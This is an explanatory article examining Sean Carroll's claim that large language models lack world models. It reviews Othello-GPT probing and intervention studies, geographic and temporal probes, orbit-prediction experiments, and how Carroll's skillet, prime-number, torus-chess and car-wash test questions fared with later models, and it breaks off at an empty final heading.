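# Responses to Sean Carroll's claim that large language models lack world models

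## What did Carroll claim about language models and the world?

Sean Carroll is a theoretical physicist and philosopher at Johns Hopkins University and the host of the podcast *Mindscape*. In the November 2023 solo episode *AI Thinks Different*, he argued that large language models do not model the world. In his view, ChatGPT and competing models can write fluently about frying pans and chess without representing a pan or a chessboard.

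Listeners, commentators and researchers have since responded to Carroll's 2023 claim that large language models lack world models, and much experimental work bears on it without mentioning him. In *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins*, Carroll (2026) said that a cognitive scientist's case had "shifted my credences". Carroll made several claims in 2023, and how far his view has changed depends on what they were.

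### How a language model works

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to answer questions. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a new number. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that the units compute when processing a text are called activations, and they differ from one text to the next. Finding out what a network represents at a given moment requires examining its activations.

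A language model receives text as tokens, usually words or parts of words. The philosopher Raphaël Millière explained this to Carroll some months before the solo episode, in the Mindscape interview *Raphaël Millière on How Artificial Intelligence Thinks* (2023), with the example that "freedom" might be split into "free" and "dom". The network is trained by next-token prediction. It receives a stretch of text such as "Paris is the capital of" and computes a probability for every token that could follow. If the probability of "France" is too low, an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise it. To write, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

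Chatbots need a second stage, in which developers train the network further on example answers and on human rankings of its responses (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Carroll's sketch of training partly blends the two stages, since at one point he describes human readers judging the sentences as the network learns from its mass of text. This mistake matters somewhat to his argument, because people who rank answers for honesty reward the network for describing the world accurately, while text prediction does so only indirectly.

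A world model is an internal representation that a system uses to produce its answers and whose parts correspond to parts of some world, such as a living room or a board game. The idea comes from psychology, where Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events.

### The argument

Carroll starts from the premise that training rewards plausible text. He illustrates this with a syllabus he asked ChatGPT to design for a course he was teaching on philosophical naturalism. The first reading on the list was an overview by the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in the *Oxford Companion to Naturalism*. The overview sounded perfect but did not exist. The citation was plausible, as training rewards, because Rosenberg could easily have written such a piece and the words in it belong together.

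Nor did anyone put a model of the world into LLMs by hand. Symbolic AI, an older school of research, tried to write knowledge into programs as explicit rules, but neural networks, which learn from data, soundly beat it. So if an LLM contains a model of the world, the model arose without anyone asking for it. Carroll says this could happen if modelling the world is the best way to produce plausible sentences and training found it. That would be "remarkable", he says, in the literal sense of worth remarking on. But he sees no reason to expect it and no evidence that it happened, and he calls this his biggest reason for thinking that it did not.

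Carroll's biggest reason is a judgement about what was likely before anyone looked. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy", which is inferring from a network's training on token prediction that it only predicts tokens. Carroll comes close to this fallacy when he says "That's all it does" of putting together words that often occur together, but he avoids it by leaving open the possibility that a model does more. Millière had already raised the objection with him, pointing out that evolution selects for reproductive success, yet nobody concludes that a person in conversation is merely maximizing reproductive success and not really thinking.

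In that earlier interview, Carroll agreed that intelligence and next-word prediction are "not incompatible things". He even said that, because people with experience of the world wrote most of the training text, it "would be weird" if an LLM could not infer some things about the world from it. Less than a year later, he said it would be remarkable if LLMs modeled the world. The two remarks are compatible only if a system can learn facts about the world without organizing them into a model, so much depends on what counts as a model.

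The next step concerns evidence. LLMs give human-sounding answers, and many people take this to show that something like human understanding produces them. Carroll replies that the answers would sound human either way, because human beings wrote the training text. The point is easy to put in Bayesian terms:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | world model) / P(answer | word association)

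If both hypotheses make a fluent answer nearly certain, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Some researchers who study neural networks agree with Carroll on this point. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note that a programmer could write a look-up table that perfectly predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe from the list of moves. They think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game.

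So Carroll looked for questions that would distinguish the two hypotheses. They had to be unfamiliar enough that word association would give the wrong answer, which is hard to arrange when the training data include most of what people have ever written. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave wrong answers to the questions he tried, including one about a skillet that had been in a hot oven the day before and one about chess on a board whose opposite edges join. In Mindscape's February 2024 *AMA*, an episode of listeners' questions, he added that a mistake alone proves little, since people make mistakes too, but that the kind of mistake matters. GPT-4 had named Aristotle as the most famous philosopher whose name begins with M, and Carroll thought this nearly impossible for a system with any model of what beginning with M means.

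Millière and Buckner draw on a distinction from cognitive science between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. A system can perform badly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so a failure doesn't prove that the ability is missing. This may apply to the Aristotle case. An LLM receives tokens rather than letters, so a mistake about first letters may be better evidence of how text enters the network than of whether the network models anything.

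The test also implies that right answers to unfamiliar questions are evidence of a world model, if wrong answers to equally unfamiliar questions are evidence against one. The exception is contamination, where the question or its answer was in the training data. Carroll suspected something similar in 2023, when he guessed that GPT was improving because it learned from users' questions.

He also reported that GPT-4, when asked, denied having a model of the world. He didn't claim that this settled anything, and it shouldn't, since he had remarked in the solo episode that GPT's makers had evidently trained it in what to say about its own consciousness.

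### No model, or no human model?

The blurb for the 2023 episode says that LLMs "do not model the world in the same way we do". Early in the recording, Carroll makes the unqualified claim that they "do not model the world". After going through his examples, he repeats both versions within about a minute.

The claim that LLMs have no world model is stronger than the claim that they have no human-like one. A network might represent the positions of chess pieces accurately, but in a format and by a procedure that no human player uses. Such a network would be a counterexample to the first claim but not to the second. To refute the second, one would have to compare the workings of the network with those of people.

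Carroll's test questions fit the weaker claim better. A mistake that no person would make is some evidence that the system does not work as a person does, but much poorer evidence that it represents nothing, since a partial or strange model would also produce strange mistakes.

The February 2024 episode shows how Carroll came to merge the two claims. A listener, Fernando del Cueto, wrote that after a year of heavy use he felt sure that LLMs model the world "in SOME way", and asked whether Carroll's definition was too stringent. Carroll said no, explaining that the question is whether LLMs "think like a human being, which means to have a model" of the world, or have merely learned which tokens tend to follow which. This treats a human-like model as the only kind, which leaves out both del Cueto's suggestion of some other kind of model and the possibility of a mixture. Li and colleagues think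 it possible that many neural networks combine a world model with rules of thumb. Such a network would get some unfamiliar questions right and others absurdly wrong.

### Stored statements or a working toy

Part of the trouble is that Carroll gave two accounts of what a model is, a few months apart, and gave no sign that he meant to change his definition. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Carroll had interviewed, quotes three definitions from the research literature in her survey *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) and observes that the field has not agreed on one either.

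In 2023 Carroll said that a model of the world is a representation inside the program that corresponds to physical reality. By his description, an LLM with such a model would contain a set of statements, such as that space is three-dimensional and that gravity attracts, and one should be able to find them there as "special knowledge centers".

Under that account, an investigator could prove Carroll wrong only by finding a separate place in the network for such a statement and showing that changing it changes the answers that depend on it. If the network's representation of gravity were spread across millions of weights, Carroll would be right. But neural networks typically spread their representations over many units, as Millière had told him, so this account comes close to making Carroll right by definition. It also makes it hard to credit animals with world models. Li and colleagues cite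 the discovery of cells in the rat's brain that work as a map of its surroundings and that the rat needs to find its way, but nobody supposes that this map consists of statements.

By February 2024, Carroll was using "model" in a different sense, to mean categories, "like frying pan and ice cream", which have features and interact in certain ways. "It's a little toy representation in some way," he said. A rat's map and a pattern of activations both fit this description much better than the earlier one.

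How would one find a toy inside a network? Li and colleagues offer a procedure, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner. Call the state of the living room *w*. A camera turns it into an image, α(*w*), and the first layers of the robot's network turn the image into activations, f(α(*w*)). Let φ(*w*) be the robot's true position on a simple floor plan. The network contains a model of the room, in a minimal sense, if there is some simple function g for which

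g(f(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

at least to a good approximation. In other words, one can read the robot's position straight off the activations. For a language model, *w* is the situation that a text describes and α(*w*) is the text.

Researchers call a function like g a probe, and they find it by training a small model on the activations. Li and colleagues add three conditions to rule out trivial successes. First, an equally simple function must not be able to recover the position directly from the camera image, because then the network would have learned nothing of interest. Second, the position must not be obvious from the network's output, because then the task would have forced the network to represent it. Third, the network must use the representation, so when an experimenter changes the activations (an intervention), the output should change to match.

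To apply this procedure to Carroll's skillet, an experimenter would use a probe to look for a pattern in the activations that tracks how hot the pan is. If no probe finds one, Carroll looks right, though a better probe might still find it. If a probe does find one, the experimenter shifts the pattern from cold to hot without changing the text. If the model's advice about picking the pan up with bare hands changes accordingly, Carroll is wrong about this case. If the advice stays the same, the network has the information but isn't using it, at least not in that form.

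Even a success would not meet every requirement of the 2024 account, because Li and colleagues ask only that a network represent the current state of a world, whereas Carroll's categories interact. Mitchell compares world models on a scale she takes from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas. The lowest level is a look-up table, which holds fixed answers to fixed questions. The levels above it are, in order, a map, an orrery (a clockwork model of the planets that shows how they move), and a simulator, which can also work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Carroll's stored statements, taken alone, are near the bottom, and his toy with interacting parts belongs with the orrery or the simulator. The 2023 account thus requires a kind of storage that neural networks are unlikely to have and that would do little for them if they had it, so the 2024 account is the better one to judge his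 claim by. In February 2025 Mitchell thought that LLMs had representations resembling maps and perhaps orreries, but she knew of little evidence for simulators.

### How sure was he?

Carroll made four points about LLMs in the 2023 episode, and said the first, that they lack world models, was the most important. The others were that LLMs have no feelings or motivations, that words such as "intelligence" and "values" mislead when people apply them to LLMs, and that it is surprisingly easy to sound human without thinking like a human.

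Carroll qualified these claims. He said he is not a technical expert on AI and has never written a language model. He thinks people should hold opinions outside their own field, but loosely, and he promised to change his mind if someone told him why he was wrong, "especially if everyone tells me the same thing". He did not consider his examples definitive, which was why he was making a podcast and not writing a paper. As a physicalist, someone who holds that the mind is part of the physical world, he sees no obstacle in principle to a computer that duplicates human reasoning. His claim was about the LLMs of 2023 and how they were developed.

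These caveats are somewhat at odds with Carroll's other remarks in the same episode, where he called it "clearly not true" that LLMs model the world and found his chess example "completely convincing". Three months later, answering del Cueto, he was more guarded. He said that he did not know, and that it was "absolutely possible" that LLMs had implicitly developed a model of the world that nobody had programmed into them. Both times, he referred his audience to the technical literature, where researchers were already debating the question.

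## Do networks trained only to predict build models of the world?

Carroll's main reason for doubt in 2023 was that nobody had asked LLMs to model the world, and he knew of no evidence that training on prediction had led them to do so anyway. In a directly relevant experiment from the year before, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict moves in Othello and then searched its activations for a representation of the board. Three of them later wrote the procedure for finding world models that uses the robot vacuum cleaner as an example.

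### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can change the colour of discs on the far side of the board, so remembering where each player has put their discs isn't enough to work out which moves are legal.

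The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. It did not receive the rules or a picture of the board, and because its weights started out random, it had no built-in information that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the network to predict the next move, which rewards legal play regardless of whether the moves are good.

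On games outside the training data, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games did worse, at 5.17%. To check whether the network had memorized games, the researchers trained another one without any game that begins with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was 0.02%.

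Legal moves alone don't show how the network finds them, so Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square, to tell from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add them up, were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27–29% error rate on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on the untrained one.

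A powerful probe might calculate the board itself from activations that contain only a record of the moves. Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was unimpressed when she first read the paper because of this possibility. Even if the activations do contain the board, the network might not use it.

The researchers therefore intervened. They took a partial game, picked one square, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different state for that square, say black instead of white. The list of moves stayed the same. In symbols, they repeatedly replaced the activations *x* with

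x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted and α sets the size of the step. They did this at several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise pick up information about the old board. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 cases the average number of errors was 0.12. Without the intervention, it was 2.68.

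This is much better evidence than the probes alone. If the probe had been calculating the board by itself, changing the activations to suit the probe would not have made the network switch to the moves that are legal on the new board. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No sequence of moves in the training data leads to such a board, so the network can't have got these answers by relying on which moves tend to follow which.

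Kenneth Li offers a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow outside the window hears two people calling out their Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves too. Later the players find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like their board. When one player rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position. Finding the seeds corresponds to probing, and rearranging them corresponds to intervention.

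### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The code for a black disc therefore reverses with every move, and a linear probe for "black" cannot reverse its reading to match.

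When the researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes read 99.6% of them correctly, up from 75%. Intervening also became easier, because they could push a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty" by adding a single fixed set of numbers to the activations at each layer, instead of making many small adjustments. Changing a disc's colour this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention, and erasing a disc left an average of 0.02.

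This deals with Mitchell's worry, because a linear probe is too weak to calculate the board from a record of the moves. She writes that she and some collaborators "tried to disprove their claims, and failed". The result also illustrates how a network can have a model that isn't human-like, since Othello-GPT represented the board in a format that the first researchers had not thought to look for.

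The network does not always rely on its representation of the board, either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. This became more common towards the end, when fewer squares were empty and each was more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Interventions on the board representation still worked late in the game, with an average error of 0.112. The network seems to use both a model and shortcuts, a combination that Carroll's answer to del Cueto left out.

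The Othello result does not depend on the particular design of Othello-GPT, which is one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, from the older GPT-2 to LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned similar representations of the board, which could be matched to one another without labelled examples up to 99% of the time. This strengthens the finding about Othello, but it is little evidence about what language models learn from ordinary text, because these models learned from lists of moves.

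### Carroll's account of the experiment

Carroll discussed the Othello work with Lex Fridman in April 2024 (*Transcript for Sean Carroll*, Lex Fridman Podcast), saying he had just heard Mitchell describe it in a talk. By his account, the probe identified the board "substantially more than by chance", but Mitchell's group then found that "at least half of the improvement was built into the probe". He added that an Othello board is far simpler than the world, and concluded, "I just don't think the data are clear on which one is true."

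The 2022 figures partly support the remark about the probe. Guessing "empty" for every square gives an error rate of 47%. The stronger probe reduced this to 26.2% on an untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one, so nearly half of the improvement over guessing did not depend on training. Mitchell's group may have calculated its figure differently. The 2023 results don't support the remark, because Nanda and colleagues' linear probe got only about 35% of squares right on an untrained network. The 99.6% accuracy on the trained network can hardly be due to the probe itself.

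More importantly, Carroll did not mention the interventions, which were in both papers. A probe may contribute to its own reading, but it does not determine the network's next move. When the network's representation of the board was altered, its moves fit the altered board, even if that board was impossible. Mitchell herself accepts that this representation has a causal role.

The data were clear by April 2024 on whether Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, and Carroll was wrong to call them unclear. But he was asking whether LLMs are good at their task because they have "the same kind of model of the world that we have in our minds". His caution on that question was reasonable, because the Othello experiments did not compare the network with people. He also told Fridman that there were interesting questions about "the ways in which large language models actually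 do represent the world", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they don't represent it at all.

### A compact model or many local rules?

A few months after the interview, student researchers in a training programme led by Nanda studied how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports that the network uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. In an example Mitchell gives, one unit responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Such rules are sometimes wrong and sometimes contradict one another, but together they nearly always produce the right board. The students thought the network had probably not also learned a single compact procedure, but they could not rule it out.

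Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the motions of the planets. The predictions are mostly accurate, but the system is cumbersome and hard to adapt. She doubts, for example, that the network could play on a ten-by-ten board.

That example is a little unfair to Othello-GPT, which has no tokens for the extra squares. The objection also leaves the earlier finding intact, because hundreds of local rules can together work out a board state that later layers then use. But the local rules do cast doubt on the claim that the network has grasped the game in general terms. That matters for Carroll's 2024 account of a model as a toy with interacting parts, because one wants to know what the toy will do in situations its builder did not foresee.

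In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained networks had learned world models by giving them new tasks. They reasoned that a network with a world model should use it when generalizing from a few examples. For Othello, they retrained networks on small sets of examples in which the right answer depended only on the state of the board, then checked whether the networks gave the same answer for different lists of moves that lead to the same board. Earlier training on Othello made no real difference to a transformer, the design used by Othello-GPT and most LLMs, which scored 0.70 out of a possible 1 with that training and 0.71 without it. Four networks of other designs improved with the training, but none scored higher than 0.68.

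Their other results suggest a less complete failure. When they retrained networks to report the board, the reported board was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Vafa and colleagues infer that the networks recover "enough of" the board for the task they learned first. Something about the board also carried over to new tasks. After more training on a new question, such as which colour has more discs, the transformer already trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

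### Orbits without Newton's law

The best-known result in the same paper is about planets. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would go. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict orbits also makes the step from Kepler to Newton.

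They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a network to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). They then retrained it on examples of the force on each planet and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities.

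The network predicted very accurately without learning the law behind its data, which seems to support Carroll strongly. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure partly to the way the network received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. An untrained network has no information about which intervals are neighbours. Training only partly corrected this, so the network lacked the accurate positions it needed to calculate distances.

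Liu's group trained networks on a simpler set of orbits, this time representing coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding some noise during training. When the network received 100 previous positions as input, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it received just two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. The network that received 100 positions made better predictions.

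The result for the force is less impressive than it looks. Over a short time step, the acceleration that the force causes is very nearly

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

A network that correctly predicts a third position from two others must compute the force. This violates one of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions, that the output should not make the representation inevitable. The ellipse is more interesting, because its dimensions are not apparent from the next position. Liu and colleagues did not report interventions on it, so it is less certain that the network uses the ellipse than that Othello-GPT uses the board.

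Liu's group regards a network that fits ellipses as a curve-fitter without real understanding. On Mitchell's scale, however, it would rank with the orrery, one level below a simulator, which makes it a limited kind of world model. Training on prediction favours whatever description predicts best, and for familiar orbits Kepler's is good enough. Failing to find Newton's law in a network is therefore weak evidence that it has no world model, but good evidence that accurate prediction need not produce the deepest one.

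### Maps and dates in language models

Carroll's claim was about systems trained on human language. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, calls Othello-GPT "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" and has "little doubt" that training on human text has the same effect. Mitchell disagrees, and finds no strong evidence yet for abstract world models in LLMs. Both accept that Othello-GPT represents the board. But a list of Othello moves determines the board completely, while text describes the world with gaps and errors, so Ng's conclusion about models trained on text needs evidence from those models.

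Gurnee and Tegmark supplied some evidence in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), a month before Carroll's solo episode. They gave language models the names of places, people, works and events, usually with no other text, and trained linear probes to read off each one's location or date. They tested the Llama-2 models, which have up to 70 billion weights, and the smaller Pythia models. For the largest Llama-2 model, the table shows how well the probes did on names they had not been trained on.

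| Names | Number in the dataset | What the probe predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
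| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |

Larger models gave better results, but using more powerful probes barely improved them. Results were worst for New York, probably because few people write about most of its schools and bridges.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could reach a high R² even if the model has no map and records only which country each place is in. The probe learns from real coordinates, so it could assign every French town to the middle of France. To test this, they trained probes with whole countries left out. The error for the missing countries rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. The probes tended to place a missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong spot. They call this result weak evidence that the model represents geography itself, and admit that a hierarchy of regional labels could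 also explain it.

They present less evidence on whether the models use this information. In one of the Llama-2 models, they fixed the activation of a single unit that tracks dates and asked for the decade in which a famous work was written. Changing the value changed the predicted decade. This intervention covered only one unit and a handful of works, far less than the 2,000 cases used to test Othello-GPT. They conjecture that representations of space and time underlie a fuller causal model of the world, but say they have not shown it.

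*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) gives a better idea of the form these representations take. It uses the same data, covering 29,503 songs, books and films and 17,381 American places, and the smallest Llama-2 model. A standard linear probe looks for a single direction in the activations along which the date increases. The new method looks for several smooth functions of the date that can each be read linearly. Together, these trace a curve on which the works lie in order of release. The method finds a corresponding surface for places. A set of crude labels such as "1970s" is a less natural explanation of these results, although the method assumes smoothness from the start. Like any probe, it doesn't show what the model does with the information found in its activations.

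Even a perfect map would not settle the case of Carroll's skillet, because a model of a pan that heats up and cools down has to change as the story goes on, while the location of Paris stays fixed. There is also some older evidence that language models track such changes. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas as finding that the changing properties of things in a text can be read from a language model's activations. Li and colleagues describe their result more cautiously, saying that the information is "at least weakly encoded".

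Knowing a fact about the world is also different from applying it. In a small test covering five solar systems, Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 LLMs (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining forces. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law appears in many texts of the kind these models learn from. The test was small and newer models have since replaced all three, but it required the models to recognize for themselves where a familiar law applied. Probes for cities or dates can't show whether a model can do that.

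## How did Carroll's test questions fare with later models?

Carroll's own tests also required a model to apply familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar setting. He put two questions to ChatGPT and two to GPT-4, its more capable successor, and was unimpressed by all four answers. LLMs generally passed an easier test of whether a cup, a book and a table stack better with the table at the bottom, but he gave that result no weight.

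### Sleeping Beauty and the skillet

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads, or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between the two wakings. When she wakes, how probable should she think heads is? Some philosophers say 1/2, because she has learned nothing new. Others say 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

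Carroll first lightly disguised the Sleeping Beauty problem, and ChatGPT identified it at once and gave both answers. He then changed the number of wakings from one or two to one or three, which changes the 1/3 answer to 1/4, and added transporter machines and some irrelevant quantum mechanics. ChatGPT called the question fascinating and tried to answer it, but didn't identify the underlying problem.

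Carroll called this "a tiny, tiny amount of evidence", and it may be even less. A student who has never heard of Sleeping Beauty could still solve the disguised version. The evidence depends on whether ChatGPT reasoned correctly about the wakings, and Carroll doesn't report what probability it gave. He also described the disguised version without quoting it, so nobody can give a later model exactly the same question.

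The skillet question is a better test. Carroll asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself if he picked up a cast iron skillet with his bare hands after he had "used yesterday to bake a pizza" at 500 degrees. The right answer is no, because the pan has had a day to cool. ChatGPT said yes, and warned of severe burns from a skillet that "has recently been used". It had replaced "yesterday" with "recently", which would have made the warning correct. Carroll attributes the mistake to "yesterday" being buried among words that usually appear in warnings about burns, which seems plausible.

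A commenter on an internet forum later tried a similar question on Claude 3 Opus, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. Claude answered that the pan was perfectly safe, since it would have cooled within an hour or two. When the commenter asked about eating the pizza, Claude replied that it was unsafe if it had sat in the pan since yesterday. Both answers were right. But the commenter's wording was easier than Carroll's, because it had "yesterday" near the start and left out the bare hands, the cast iron and the mention of injury.

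### The product of two integers

Carroll asked GPT-4 whether the chance of getting a prime number by multiplying two integers increases "as the numbers grow larger". A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, so the product of two integers above 1 is never prime. Carroll's answer was therefore that the chance is always zero.

He admitted that his wording had a loophole, because 1 is an integer too, but thought it shouldn't matter when the numbers are growing. On one natural reading it does matter. Suppose one draws two numbers at random from 1 to n. Their product is prime only if one of them is 1 and the other is prime, so

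P(prime product) = 2π(n) / n²

where π(n) is the number of primes up to n. There are 4 primes up to 10, which gives 8/100, or 8%. There are 25 up to 100, which gives 50/10,000, or 0.5%. GPT-4's opening answer was that a prime result is very unlikely and becomes even less likely as the numbers grow. On this reading, that is correct.

The rest of GPT-4's answer was worse because it contradicted itself. It noted the special case of multiplying by 1 and correctly stated that the product of two integers above 1 cannot be prime. But in its summary, it wrote that such a product is "almost always" composite (not prime), and that this becomes more likely with larger numbers. Carroll concluded that GPT-4 has no idea what primeness is. However, GPT-4 had already stated the relevant fact, so it may have failed to apply the fact rather than lacked it.

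A listener posted another attempt with GPT-4 under the episode. The new prompt specified positive integers greater than 1 and asked whether their product is more or less likely to be prime than the original numbers. GPT-4 correctly concluded that the product is never prime, but it also called the product "less likely" to be prime, which implies that it could be. It also said the product always has at least four divisors, which is false for 2 × 2. The answer is an improvement, but it isn't evidence of progress between models because the wording had changed and the model was still GPT-4.

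### Chess on a torus

In his favourite example, Carroll asked GPT-4 to imagine a chessboard whose opposite edges join to form a torus, as on the screen of the video game Asteroids. He asked whether one could say if White or Black would generally win.

The kings start on e1 and e8, at opposite ends of the same column. Joining the top and bottom edges makes these squares neighbours, so White, who moves first, can take the black king at once. GPT-4's answer correctly explained that pieces could cross from one edge to the other, but didn't apply this to the starting position. It discussed White's usual first-move advantage and the lack of data on this variant, and concluded that the outcome would depend on the players' adaptability.

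Carroll called the question "very, very easy", but two listeners disputed his answer. The black queen, a black bishop and a black knight all attack White's king across the joined edge. One listener argued that White has no legal way out of check, so Black has already won by checkmate. Another argued that the position is illegal because both kings are in check. Carroll's answer requires capturing the king, which the official rules don't allow. Still, all three answers depend on noticing how the joined edges affect the starting position, and GPT-4 didn't notice. Of the four questions, this one supports Carroll best. Nobody appears to have published a re-run with a later model.

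### Altering the question

Carroll published the questions with their answers, and people have discussed them online, so newer models may have seen them in training. Even a perfect score on a re-run would now prove little.

One remedy is to change the question so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, one could ask about a skillet used a minute ago, or about chess on a cylinder that joins only the left and right edges, which keeps the kings apart. No one seems to have published such tests of Carroll's 2023 questions, but several exist for a newer puzzle he took up in 2026.

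In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Carroll put a version of the puzzle to Chandra Sripada, the cognitive scientist who shifted his credences, and said that an LLM "will inevitably" recommend walking.

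This was already untrue in February. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the question ten times for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many LLMs. Five models chose driving every time, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 sometimes did, and 33 never did. Not every right answer came from good reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes chose driving on the grounds that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-metre drive.

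A model might also say drive because it favours driving in general. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested for this by varying the distance, *d*, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They measured how strongly seven models preferred walking:

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

They did this for the car wash and, as a comparison, for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the car's presence as essential would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, however short. Instead, the two curves had much the same shape in every model:

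s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for coffee + δ

where δ was a roughly constant shift towards driving. At 100 metres, six of the seven models still preferred walking. The seventh preferred driving, but it had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away.

These results fit Carroll's account of word association fairly well. If "wash my car" simply made "drive" a more likely word, one would expect a shift of this kind. But the researchers measured each preference right after the question, before the model could write out any reasoning. All seven models had weights that anyone can download, and the strongest commercial models were not tested.

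Li and colleagues also wrote 100 new pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes the need for a vehicle. They finalized the pairs before showing them to any model, and kept only those where human raters agreed that the change reverses the right choice. They then tested the July 2026 versions of ten models. The table shows how often some of these models chose the more demanding option, such as driving, when the situation required it and when it didn't.

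| | Required | Not required | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

A model that ignored the situation would have a difference of zero. Most of the models are far from zero, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters. Memorization can't easily explain these results, since the questions were new and the two versions of each were almost identical. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it also acted on requirements that weren't there, so its perfect score on the original car wash question may be partly due to caution.

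The models did worst on questions where an object has to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time. By the summer of 2026, good models responded to most small changes in a situation but still missed some that would be obvious to a person who stopped to think.

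### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

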